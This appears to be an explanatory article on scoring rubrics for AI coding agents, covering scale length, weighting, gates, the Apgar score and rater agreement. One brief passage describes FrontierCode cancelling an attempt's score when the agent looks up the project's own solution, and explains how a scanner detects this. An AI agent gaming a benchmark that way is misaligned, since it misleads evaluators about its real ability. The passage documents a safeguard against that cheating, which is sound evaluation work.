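*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models each used all three scales to score the same 150 items, which included summaries, answers to questions and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical.

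| Scale | Human–model agreement | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The experiment varied the range of the scale but not the number of levels, so it does not show that fewer levels are better. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so 3.7 out of 5 was as acceptable as 74 out of 100. The experiment did not test a 0-to-2 scale, and shorter ranges were not always better, since 0 to 10 did not beat 0 to 100.

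The scale with the highest agreement also depended on the material. It was 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. The differences in the table are small enough that a team with well-written anchors on another scale has little reason to switch.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing up someone's schooldays in answer to a medical question. To choose a scale, it ran a small test in which three judge models scored 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten points. Exact agreement was 40.0% with five points, 33.3% with seven, 6.7% with nine and 13.3% with ten.

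The sample was small, and the number of matching cases fell from 12 with five points to 4 with ten. The spread between the judges' scores, as a share of the scale, changed much less, rising from 0.073 with five points to 0.088 with ten, although it reached 0.113 with eight. This fits the pattern in the cutoff example, where longer scales produce many more disagreements but smaller ones. The test did not include two-point or three-point scales, so it supports five points over ten but cannot show whether three points are better than five.

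Research on questionnaires is much older and generally supports using more than three levels. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The researchers checked how well the two sets of ratings correlated and how well the ratings predicted the person's overall opinion of the place.

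| Levels | Correlation with the repeat ratings | Correlation with overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The three-level scale ranked last in both columns. It was also the worst at separating people who thought highly of a place from people who thought poorly of it. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The three-level scale was significantly less repeatable than scales with six to eleven levels, but the difference between it and the two-level scale was not significant. None of the differences in the last column was significant.

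This result suggests that a middle level does not automatically improve a scale. But the study differs from rubric scoring in two ways. Its scales had labels only at the ends, "very poor" and "very good", so the middle of the three-level scale had no description. And each person rated a place they had chosen, so the study measured whether people repeated their own ratings, while rubric scoring needs different raters to agree about the same artifact.

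Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, used computer simulations to study agreement between raters. Reliability rose most sharply between two and three levels, kept rising up to about seven, and then hardly changed. However, each simulation held exact agreement constant as levels were added, which weakens what otherwise seems the best available argument for three levels over two. Two simulated raters might give identical scores 60% of the time whether they had two options or a hundred. Identical scores are much less likely to occur by chance with a hundred options, so a measure that corrects for chance will give a higher reliability. Real raters agree exactly less often on longer scales, as in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, where exact agreement fell from 40.0% to 13.3%. The simulations therefore show how much reliability a longer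 scale could gain if exact agreement did not fall.

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, recommend between four and seven levels for questionnaires, provided that people can tell the levels apart. For a software rubric, that condition matters more than the recommended number.

### Choosing the number of levels

For a narrow criterion, pass/fail is usually the best choice. In the Terraform task, the agent either warned that deployment might replace the load balancer or it did not. When a narrow criterion seems to call for partial credit, it often contains two requirements. "The file has column headings and keeps accented letters" works better as two criteria, because a rater can then record which part failed. Similarly, each criterion in *SLR-EVAL* tests one flaw or one decision and states which near misses earn no credit, so the cutoff between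 pass and fail is written down.

Broad dimensions such as robustness are harder to reduce to pass/fail. With a single cutoff, the CSV export that garbles some names must get the same score as either an export that loses records or one that works perfectly. Two cutoffs give each of the three its own score. A 0-to-2 scale is therefore a sensible default for such dimensions, provided that the rubric's author can describe a 1 by something a rater can observe. If the best available description is "somewhere in between", pass/fail will lose little information and give raters less to disagree about.

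A three-level scale also becomes finer when a team averages repeated scores. Three runs of Trace2Eval's judge model can give a dimension any of seven averages, from 0 to 2 in steps of a third.

Five levels are defensible when differences in severity matter and the rubric's author can describe all four boundaries. Pulipaka and colleagues used five levels to score a chatbot's misuse of memories, which can range from a stray remark to a badly misdirected answer. To score whether it used helpful memories, they used three levels (failure, partial success and success) because finer distinctions had proved hard to validate in a pilot. There is little support for using ten levels to grade software, since few dimensions have nine boundaries that a rater could check.

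A team unsure how many levels to use can have two people independently score a small sample on five levels. If the scorers keep confusing two neighbouring levels even with better anchors, the team can merge those levels before scoring the rest.

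## How are the scores added up, and do the weights matter?

After scoring each dimension 0, 1 or 2, most evaluators combine the scores into one number so they can rank agents. The plain sum of five dimensions runs from 0 to 10. A weighted sum, such as the one Shi and colleagues use, lets some dimensions count more than others and gives a perfect artifact 100. Equal weights give the same ranking as the plain sum, and 8 out of 10 becomes 80.

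Artifacts P and Q from the CSV example both have an unweighted sum of 8. P implements everything the user asked for but does not start, while Q runs with small faults. P scores higher under one set of unequal weights, and Q scores higher under another.

| Requirements / execution / robustness / readability / documentation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 / 30 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 70 | 75 |
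| 50 / 20 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 80 | 70 |

Both unequal weightings give requirements the most weight and execution the second most, and a sensible team could choose either. P is one level better than Q on requirements and one level better on robustness, but two levels worse on execution. P therefore scores higher only if the weights for requirements and robustness add up to more than twice the weight for execution.

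### What adding assumes

Adding the scores treats the step from 0 to 1 as worth the same as the step from 1 to 2. This is doubtful for the robustness anchors in the CSV task, where an export stops losing records when it moves from 0 to 1 and stops garbling letters when it moves from 1 to 2. Many users would care more about the lost records.

The tie between P and Q depends on equal spacing, because Q has two 1s and P has none. If a 1 is worth 1.5 points, Q's sum rises to 9 and P's stays at 8. If a 1 is worth half a point, Q's sum falls to 7. A team can write such values into its rubric, but choosing them is as much a matter of judgement as choosing the weights.

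Adding also lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another, and the weights determine by how much. Under the 40/30/10/10/10 weighting, full marks for robustness, readability and documentation earn P the same 30 points that it loses by failing to start. Execution would need more than half the total weight to ensure that a program that runs always beats one that doesn't, because the best program that fails to run scores 100 minus that weight and the worst one that runs scores only that weight. This would leave less than half the weight for all the other dimensions, which is why some rubrics instead cancel credit when a prerequisite fails.

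A total also doesn't show which dimensions the points came from. Five dimensions with three levels each allow 243 different profiles but only 11 unweighted totals. Of the 15 profiles that add up to 8, five have one 0 and four 2s, like P's, and ten have two 1s and three 2s, like Q's. A total of 5 can come from 51 different profiles.

### The weight on paper and the weight in practice

If every agent scores 2 on execution, that dimension adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking, even with a weight of 90%. The weight written in the rubric is called the nominal weight, and a dimension's influence on the differences between totals is called its effective weight.

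One way to measure it is to ask how much of the variance in the totals comes from each dimension. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If a dimension's points are its contribution to the total out of 100, then:

**effective weight = covariance of the dimension's points with the total ÷ variance of the total**

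These shares add up to 100%. In the invented example below, four agents all produce programs that run.

| Agent | Execution (50%) | Robustness (30%) | Documentation (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 85 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| **Effective weight** | **0%** | **36%** | **64%** | |

Each agent earns either 30 or 15 points for robustness, always 7.5 away from the average, so the variance is 7.5² = 56.25. For documentation, each agent earns either 20 or 0, which gives a variance of 10² = 100. The two scores are uncorrelated in this group, so each one's covariance with the total equals its own variance, and the variance of the totals is 156.25. Documentation has the smallest nominal weight but the most influence on the totals, because the agents differ on it by two levels.

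Suppose a fifth agent joins the comparison. Its program doesn't start, and it scores 1 for robustness and 2 for documentation, for a total of 35. The effective weight of execution rises from 0% to 78%, and the effective weight of documentation falls from 64% to less than 1%. Effective weights therefore depend on which agents are compared. As agents improve and nearly all their programs run, minor dimensions will increasingly determine the ranking, even if nobody changes the rubric.

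A team could counter this by dividing the scores on each dimension by their standard deviation, so that all dimensions have the same spread. But then an agent's total would change whenever another agent was added to the benchmark. For a benchmark that tracks progress over time, it is better to keep the original scores and publish the effective weights.

### Expert, fitted or equal weights

Many teams ask experts how much each dimension should count, as Shi and colleagues did for Trace2Eval. A team can also collect expert verdicts on whole artifacts and use regression to find the weights that make the total scores best match those verdicts. Regression also fits chance patterns in the sample that do not recur in new cases, even though it sounds more objective than asking experts for weights.

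*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining the same information. The studies concern psychology patients and students, not software. Each figure in the table is the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The random weights varied in size, but all had the correct sign.

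| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the human judges in every row. Dawes concludes that people are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. This is a good reason to have raters score each dimension separately and to add the scores with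 a formula.

Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows. The exception had by far the most data, with 861 patients and 11 predictors. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones. An eleven-dimension rubric would therefore need 165 to 220 artifacts with expert verdicts, but the calibration study for Trace2Eval had 56. The verdicts would also have to be fairly consistent, which METR's experience with project maintainers makes doubtful.

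Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offers a mathematical explanation for the success of equal weights. He assumes that the predictors are unrelated to each other and have the same spread, and that the best weight for each could lie anywhere in a range 0.5 wide, such as 0.25 to 0.75. He then replaces all the weights with the midpoint. The loss for one predictor, as a share of the variance in the outcome, is the square of the error in its weight. The error is never more than 0.25, and its average square is 1/48, or about 2%. (Wainer gives 1/96, but his calculation omits the probability density, which doubles the result.)

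For five dimensions, the expected loss is 5/48, or about 10% of the variance. If the best possible weights explained 70% of the variance in expert verdicts, equal weights would explain about 60%. That loss is modest given that equal weights don't have to be estimated, but it is larger than Wainer's "almost no loss in accuracy" suggests.

### Does the case for equal weights carry over to software?

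Rubrics meet one of Wainer's conditions by design, since a higher score always means better work. Another condition is that the predictors correlate positively, which is probably true of many software dimensions but not all. For example, an agent that adds many features may make its code harder to read.

In an example from Dawes, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.93 if X and Y correlate at 0.5, but only 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5.

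Even when the totals from two weightings have a correlation of 0.80, they can rank many pairs of artifacts differently. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one pair in five will change places when the weights change from X + 2Y to 2X + Y. Equal weights may therefore work well for sorting hundreds of artifacts into good and bad but not for deciding which of two leading agents is better.

Wainer also limits his conclusion to cases where prediction is the only aim. The weights in a rubric also affect what developers improve, because they use the total to decide. Equal weights would give a very readable program that never starts the same total as an unreadable one that works.

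Equal weights are still a reasonable choice when experts disagree and no dimension is clearly more important. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. City policymakers could not agree on how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers gave the three factors equal weight and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. They found one that was more effective and less likely to injure people than the bullet then in use, and the city adopted it.

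The equal weights helped to find that bullet, but any positive weights would have ranked it above the old one because it was better on every count. Similarly, if one software artifact is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on at least one, it scores higher under any positive weights. Neither P nor Q meets this condition, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

### Weighted trees of criteria

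A plain sum of hundreds of narrow criteria gives the most weight to whatever the rubric divides most finely. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded the attempts on 8,316 pass/fail criteria. The rubric for one paper has 1,963 criteria, of which 1,815 check whether some part of the experiments ran and only 22 check whether the results matched the paper's. In a plain sum, running the experiments would account for 92% of the score and matching the paper's results for 1%.

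Starace and colleagues avoid this by arranging the criteria in a tree. The whole task is at the top and branches into its main parts, then into smaller parts, and finally into single criteria. Each part's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, with weights based on importance relative to the other parts in the same branch.

A small tree for the CSV task could have two branches, with a weight of 3 for the export and 1 for the instructions. If the export has three equally weighted criteria and the instructions have six, each export criterion is worth 3/4 × 1/3 = 25% of the total, and each instructions criterion is worth 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4%. The instructions count for a quarter of the score however many criteria the author adds, whereas in a plain sum these six would count for two thirds. The same arithmetic works with 0-to-2 scores if the evaluator first divides them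 by 2.

Someone still has to choose the weights in a tree, and different choices can change the results a great deal. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks correct, in effect giving everything else a weight of zero. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one with the same harness. Its results on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, well below the 0.80 in Dawes's example. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, yet Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of a rubric would be equally valid.

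### Modelling the levels as steps

Statisticians in educational testing have a way to drop the assumption of equal spacing. Masters (1982) treats each level as a step with its own difficulty. In the partial credit model, which he introduced in *A Rasch model for partial credit scoring*, the probability of each score depends on the ability of the person taking the test and on those difficulties:

**ln(probability of score k ÷ probability of score k − 1) = ability − difficulty of step k**

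For a software rubric, the agent takes the place of the person, and each dimension has its own pair of step difficulties. Suppose that on robustness the step from 0 to 1 has difficulty −1 and the step from 1 to 2 has difficulty 2. An agent with ability 0 then has a 24% chance of scoring 0, a 67% chance of scoring 1 and a 9% chance of scoring 2. For an agent with ability 2, the chances are 2%, 49% and 49%. The two steps need not be equally hard, and their difficulties can differ between dimensions. *Partial Credit model*, in the guide to the statistics program Winsteps, explains that there is no reason to think "almost correct" means the same thing on different questions.

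The model is useful for finding levels that agents rarely reach, but it leaves P and Q tied, because it gives the same ability estimate to any two agents that face the same dimensions and have the same plain sum. It also assumes that one underlying ability explains the scores on all dimensions. The difficulty of a step doesn't measure its value to the user, since an obscure improvement to the documentation might be very hard to achieve and hardly matter. Verhelst and Verstralen, in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, even argue against interpreting the model's parameters as the difficulties of successive steps.

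### The Apgar score

Doctors and midwives have assessed newborn babies by adding up five 0-to-2 scores for some 70 years. The American doctor Virginia Apgar proposed the method in 1953 for use in the delivery room. The rater scores heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, which gives a total out of 10. For heart rate, 0 means no heartbeat, 1 means fewer than 100 beats a minute, and 2 means 100 to 140.

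Apgar gave the five signs equal weight because she wanted a score that staff could determine easily without interfering with the baby's care. *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room* (2015) notes that the signs are not equally important.

Apgar reported that independent raters never differed by more than one point from the score they settled on, according to *Enhanced Monitoring of the Preterm Infant during Stabilization in the Delivery Room*. O'Donnell, Kamlin and colleagues (2006) found less agreement in *Interobserver variability of the 5-minute Apgar score*. They showed 42 doctors, nurses and midwives ten-second videos of 30 newborns, supplied the heart rate from a monitor, and asked them to score the other four signs. The observers' scores varied widely on all four, for both healthy and sick babies. The staff at the births had given totals that averaged 2.4 points higher than theirs.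 Ten seconds of video provides less information than being in the room, which may explain part of that gap but not the disagreement among observers of the same video.

Raters agree more on some signs than on others, which supports the advice to write anchors that a rater can observe. In *A critical appraisal of tools for delivery room assessment*, Niemuth, Küster and colleagues conclude that raters agree best on heart rate, which they can count. Colour is unreliable, partly because the light, and even green or pink curtains, can change how a baby looks. Raters may also skip scoring each sign separately. Health workers interviewed for *Understanding stakeholder perspectives on Apgar score, cyanosis and identifying jaundice* said that healthy babies often received an automatic 9.

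Despite these problems, the total is a strong predictor of death rates in groups of babies. In *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China*, about 47% of babies who scored 0 to 3 at both one and five minutes died, compared with 0.05% of those who scored 7 to 10 both times. *Association between Apgar scores of 7 to 9 and neonatal mortality* found differences even near the top of the scale. Among Swedish babies born at term, those who scored 9 at ten minutes had almost five times the odds of dying as those who scored 10.

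The total is much less informative about one baby. *The Apgar Score* (2015), a statement by the American associations of paediatricians and obstetricians, warns that the score does not predict whether an individual baby will die or have neurological problems, and should not be used to do so. Likewise, an average over 129 software tasks can show a difference between two agents even if the total for a single artifact is a poor guide to whether someone should use it.

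A plain sum also suits newborns better than software, because the five Apgar signs depend on each other. A baby whose heart has stopped will not keep breathing or stay pink, so it cannot get a high total. A program that does not start can still earn full marks for documentation, which raises its total.

Even with newborns' Apgar scores, the total loses information that the separate scores contain. *The Apgar score and race* suggests that Apgar kept colour, the sign her colleagues argued about most, because it changes more slowly than heart rate and breathing. A baby with poor colour but a strong heartbeat and good breathing is recovering, while another baby with the same total may be getting worse. The American associations recommend a form that also records any treatment the baby was receiving, because a score given during resuscitation does not mean the same as one for a baby breathing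 unaided.

### Reporting the profile and testing the weights

Evaluators of software agents should publish the score on each dimension alongside the total, and recalculate the ranking using equal weights, the experts' weights and one or two other sets that a critic could defend. If the order stays the same, the choice of weights hardly matters for that comparison. Otherwise, the evaluator should say which weights change it.

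The order of P and Q changes easily with the weights. If every possible set of weights on the five dimensions is equally likely, P scores higher 56% of the time and Q 44%. Many of those sets are absurd, such as those that give documentation 90% of the weight, so it is more useful to know which weights settle the order. P can never rank above Q if execution gets at least as much weight as requirements and at least as much as robustness.

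## When should failure on one requirement cancel or cap the total?

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strengths can offset failures. Shi and colleagues use one in which no single failure cancels or caps the total, so a program that does not run could still score 80 out of 100. A non-compensatory rule limits this offsetting by making some or all of the credit depend on meeting an essential requirement.

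### Four non-compensatory rules

In these formulas, T is the weighted total out of 100, and a criterion counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

- **Hard gate.** Failing the requirement cancels all credit: score = T × requirement.
- **Cap.** Failing the requirement limits the total to a ceiling C: score = T if the requirement passes, and the smaller of T and C if it fails.
- **Sequential prerequisite.** A later criterion earns credit only if an earlier one passes: credit for the later criterion = earlier × later.
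- **All-must-pass rule.** One failure anywhere cancels everything: score = 100 × criterion 1 × criterion 2 × … × criterion n.

The table applies them to the CSV artifacts, with equal weights. A dimension passes if it scores at least 1.

| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80 | 80 |
| Hard gate on execution | 0 | 80 |
| Cap of 50 if execution fails | 50 | 80 |
| Robustness counts only if execution passes | 60 | 80 |
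| All five dimensions must pass | 0 | 100 |

All four rules break the tie in Q's favour, but they differ in the score they give P. The right score depends on how useful the rest of P is when the application doesn't start. Clear code and good instructions are then useless to someone who can't program, so a 0 is fair. A developer who plans to repair P would learn more from the cap, because a hard gate gives P the same score as an empty folder.

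A sequential prerequisite suits cases where the later requirement makes no sense without the earlier one. *Mind2Web 2*, described below, gives the example of finding a certain paper and then its first author's email address. If the paper is wrong, checking the address is pointless. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, lets any criterion depend on others and counts it as failed if any of those others fails. For P, the rule overrides the principle of counting each defect once, so before scoring starts, a team should write down which dimensions depend on execution.

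### Gate first, then average

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) combines gates with partial credit. Its 130 tasks are web searches, not programming: an agent gathers information from live websites and writes an answer that cites them. The criteria form a tree, as in PaperBench, and each one at the lowest level is pass/fail. Every criterion or group of criteria is either critical or non-critical. A group's score follows from its members:

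1. If any critical member scores less than 1, the group scores 0.
2. Otherwise, the group's score is the average of its non-critical members.
3. If all its members are critical and all score 1, the group scores 1.

One task requires five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and the five pieces are non-critical, so an answer with four correct pieces scores 0.8 if it keeps to the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Every check within a piece is critical, so a wardrobe that fails one requirement scores 0.

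When a group has both critical and non-critical members, the critical ones only determine whether the group can score and don't count toward the average. If execution were critical in the CSV rubric, Q would score 75, the average of its other four dimensions, instead of 80.

The benchmark reports Partial Completion, which is the average score across tasks, and Success Rate, which is the share of tasks with a perfect score. The best agent in the original comparison, OpenAI Deep Research, had a Partial Completion of 0.54 and a Success Rate of 0.28. People who attempted 30 of the tasks reached 0.79 and 0.54. Although these agents are now old, their results show that both figures are useful, because agents with the same average can differ in how often they get a perfect score. ChatGPT Search and OpenAI's Operator both had a Partial Completion of 0.26, but their Success Rates were 0.06 and 0.10.

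Deciding which requirements are critical takes judgement. An evaluator who had not helped build the scoring programs reviewed 15 of the rubrics and accepted them all, but suggested changing how strictly two of them award partial credit. One suggestion was to remove partial credit from part of the tree, though the evaluator also considered the existing rule reasonable.

### Blocking checks in FrontierCode

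FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, applies a hard gate to code changes. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria and marked as blockers those a change had to meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). In the benchmark's first version, a change that failed any blocker scored 0, and any other change received the weighted share of the criteria it met. Cognition also reported the share of changes that passed every blocker.

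*Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis scores its own run of FrontierCode 2.0, which uses Cognition's tasks, tests and rubrics. An attempt still scores 0 if it fails any blocker. If it passes every blocker, it gets at least 70%, and the remaining criteria determine how much of the other 30% it earns. No single attempt can score between 0 and 70%, so passing the blockers matters more than all the other criteria combined.

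An attempt also scores 0 if the agent looked up the project's own solution, however good the resulting code. An automatic scanner checks the trajectory and cancels the score in clear cases, such as opening the original pull request. It sends less certain cases, such as fetching files from a copy of the project, to a judge model, but only if the attempt would otherwise have passed.

### Softer alternatives

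An evaluator can also reward complete work without cancelling the credit for incomplete work. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, did this in an early benchmark of 175 office and programming tasks at a simulated software company. Each task has several checkpoints worth points, and half the score is reserved for full completion:

**score = 50 × share of points earned + 50 if every checkpoint passes**

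When half the score is reserved for full completion, an attempt that earns 90% of the points scores 45, and finishing the remaining 10% raises it to 100. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the points on average, so the reserve lowered its score by nine percentage points compared with plain partial credit.

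The reserve doesn't help separate P from Q. Neither has full marks, so both miss the completion bonus and score 40, even though one won't start and the other has a few garbled names.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) instead reports partial credit and violations separately. For each task, a language model writes a checklist of 4 to 15 items based on the instructions and the official tests. A judge model then reads the log of the agent's run and marks each item yes, no or undecided. Partial credit is the fraction of decided items marked yes. A second score, called Perfect, is 0 if the judge marked any item no and 1 otherwise.

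One version of the partial score counts the official test result as an extra item, so a run that satisfies all nine items on its checklist but fails the tests scores 9/10 instead of 9/9. This prevents a failed run from getting full marks, but the cap is very mild and weakens as the checklist gets longer. A failed run can score at most 0.80 with four checklist items and 0.94 with fifteen.

Partial credit can reveal changes that a hard gate would hide. Qin and colleagues compared agent runs with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions for the type of task. In 879 pairs, both runs failed the official tests, so a gate on those tests would have given every run a 0. With the skill, partial credit was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

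The Perfect score can't replace running the tests, since it matched the official result in only 66.4% of 4,455 runs. Undecided items also don't count as violations, so a run may get a perfect score because the log contained too little evidence for the judge to find a violation.

### What a gate does to reliability

A mistake at a gate costs more than the same mistake elsewhere. Suppose an artifact works and deserves 80, but the rater wrongly fails it on execution 10% of the time. With a hard gate, its score is 80 nine times out of ten and 0 the other time. The standard deviation is:

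**points lost × √(error rate × (1 − error rate)) = 80 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 24 points**

In a plain sum, the same mistake lowers the total by only the 20 points for execution, and the standard deviation is 6. With a cap of 50, the mistake lowers the total by 30 points, and the standard deviation is 9.

Averaging over 129 such tasks with independent mistakes reduces the standard deviation from 24 to about 2. But the average score still falls from 80 to 72, however many tasks there are. If the gate wrongly fails every agent equally often, their ranking should stay the same. The ranking may change if the gate rejects one agent's valid but unusual solutions more often than another's.

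Scoring each artifact several times helps more if the evaluator combines the verdicts before applying the gate. Suppose three runs give Q a 2, a 2 and a mistaken 0 for execution. Gating each run separately and averaging the totals lowers Q's score by about 27 points, while gating on the majority verdict doesn't lower it. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Rounding the average grade is less safe than taking the majority, because grades of 2, 0 and 0 average 0.67, which rounds to 1 and passes the gate even though two of the three grades indicated that the program did not work.

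An all-must-pass rule is much more vulnerable to rater error, because one mistaken fail on any criterion fails the whole artifact. If a rater judges each of 20 independent criteria correctly 95% of the time, a perfect artifact is marked perfect only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. The average of the same 20 verdicts would usually be between 90% and 100%. To recognise a perfect artifact 90% of the time, the rater would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each criterion.

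These mistakes mostly make agents look worse. An artifact with one real defect passes all 20 criteria less than 2% of the time, because the rater must miss that defect and get everything else right. A low pass rate can therefore result from noisy scoring as well as poor work. In *Mind2Web 2*, a human check attributed only 7 errors in 720 verdicts to the judge, but a typical rubric has 34 criteria at the lowest level. If such errors are independent, the judge gets all 34 verdicts right only about 72% of the time, although not every wrong verdict changes the final score.

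Repeated votes can reduce the problem. Artificial Analysis uses an all-must-pass rule for a set of 124 questions about code, averaging between ten and eleven criteria each. It collects five votes from a judge model on every criterion and has reworded 127 criteria to make verdicts more consistent. If the five votes were independent and each was right 95% of the time, a majority vote would pass a perfect artifact with 20 criteria 98% of the time. Votes from the same model tend to be wrong on the same criteria, so the real gain is probably smaller.

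Rater mistakes also spread along a chain of prerequisites. If five steps each depend on the one before, and the rater wrongly fails each step 5% of the time, a perfect attempt earns 86% of the credit on average, compared with 95% without the dependencies.

### Where to put the gate

On a 0-to-2 scale, a gate can require at least a 1, so that only a 0 cancels the total, or it can require a 2. The choice makes no difference for P and Q, but it does for other artifacts. Shi and colleagues describe an online shop whose first page loaded but whose navigation and data retrieval failed. All three scoring runs gave it a 1 for execution. Requiring a 1 would leave the shop's total intact, although nobody could buy anything from it. Requiring a 2 would cancel that total, but would also cancel the total of a useful program with one small fault.

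A hard gate is usually safer between 0 and 1 than between 1 and 2, because only a clear failure should cancel all credit. In Trace2Eval, the judge model's scores matched the reference scores on whether the work deserved a 0 in 93.0% of cases across all dimensions. On execution, however, about 3 of the 56 artifacts got a 0 in one set of scores and a 2 in the other, so the two sets would give different gate results at either boundary.

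A team can avoid this choice by making the gate a separate yes/no criterion, such as "a user can download a CSV file from the running application", and scoring the details of execution from 0 to 2. It could also let a 0 cancel the total and a 1 cap it at 60. Mistaking Q's 2 for a 1 would then lower Q's total from 80 to 60 instead of to 0.

Gates work best for facts that a rater can check by running the artifact, such as whether the application starts. Raters who disagree can settle the matter by running it again. Reading the logs is a poor substitute. When Qin and colleagues asked people to rate agents' progress from logs alone, runs that passed the official tests averaged 8.86 out of 10 and runs that failed them averaged 7.88.

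In six of its longer banking tasks, *Bank-World* (2026) gives partial credit for rubric criteria only if the agent passes every deterministic check, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same result. *AutomationBench* (2026) uses an all-must-pass rule for office tasks such as sending an email and updating a sales record. It uses only exact checks of the final data, with no judge model, so its verdicts don't have the random errors that make such rules unreliable elsewhere.

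A gate on style is harder to justify. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the other lines directly to the same output. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed a blocker and scored 0. Lu and colleagues object that the warning would be split between two outputs if someone later changed where the function writes. That is a fair reason to ask for a correction, and a gate makes sense in a benchmark that tries to predict whether a maintainer would merge the code. For most other purposes, a fault that takes a minute to fix should lower the weighted sum by a few points.

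A gate that runs the artifact can still be wrong, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed, so evaluators should test a gate before using it. For FrontierCode, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, then tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. For the CSV task, the valid solution might put the export button on a different page, and the incomplete one might produce a file with headings but no records. The gate needs rewriting if it rejects the valid solution or accepts the incomplete one.

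## How is agreement measured on a three-level scale?

Evaluators check whether scores depend on the rater by having two or more raters score the same artifacts independently and comparing the results. The choice of statistic matters because two raters who give the same score 88% of the time can have a kappa of 0.82 or −0.06, depending on how often they use each score.

### Exact and within-one agreement

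Exact agreement is the share of artifacts that get the same score from both raters. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever both raters give nearly everything a 2, even if they never agree on which artifacts are flawed.

Within-one agreement also counts scores that differ by one level as a match. This is a demanding standard on a ten-level scale, but on a 0-to-2 scale it excludes only a 0 paired with a 2. Seven of the nine possible pairs of scores count as matches, so two raters who scored uniformly at random would agree 78% of the time on average. A rater who gave every artifact a 1 would have 100% agreement with any other rater.

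Two-point disagreements are more useful than the agreement percentage. When one rater gives an artifact a 0 and the other gives it a 2, usually one of them missed something important or the anchors are unclear, so someone should look at each case.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach if they kept their score frequencies but scored independently of each other:

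**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

The expected agreement is the product of the two raters' frequencies for each score, summed over the three scores. Two invented tables show how much these frequencies matter. In each, raters A and B score 100 artifacts on one dimension.

| Lopsided table | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
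| **A gives 1** | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **A gives 2** | 0 | 6 | 88 |

| Balanced table | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| **A gives 1** | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| **A gives 2** | 0 | 3 | 29 |

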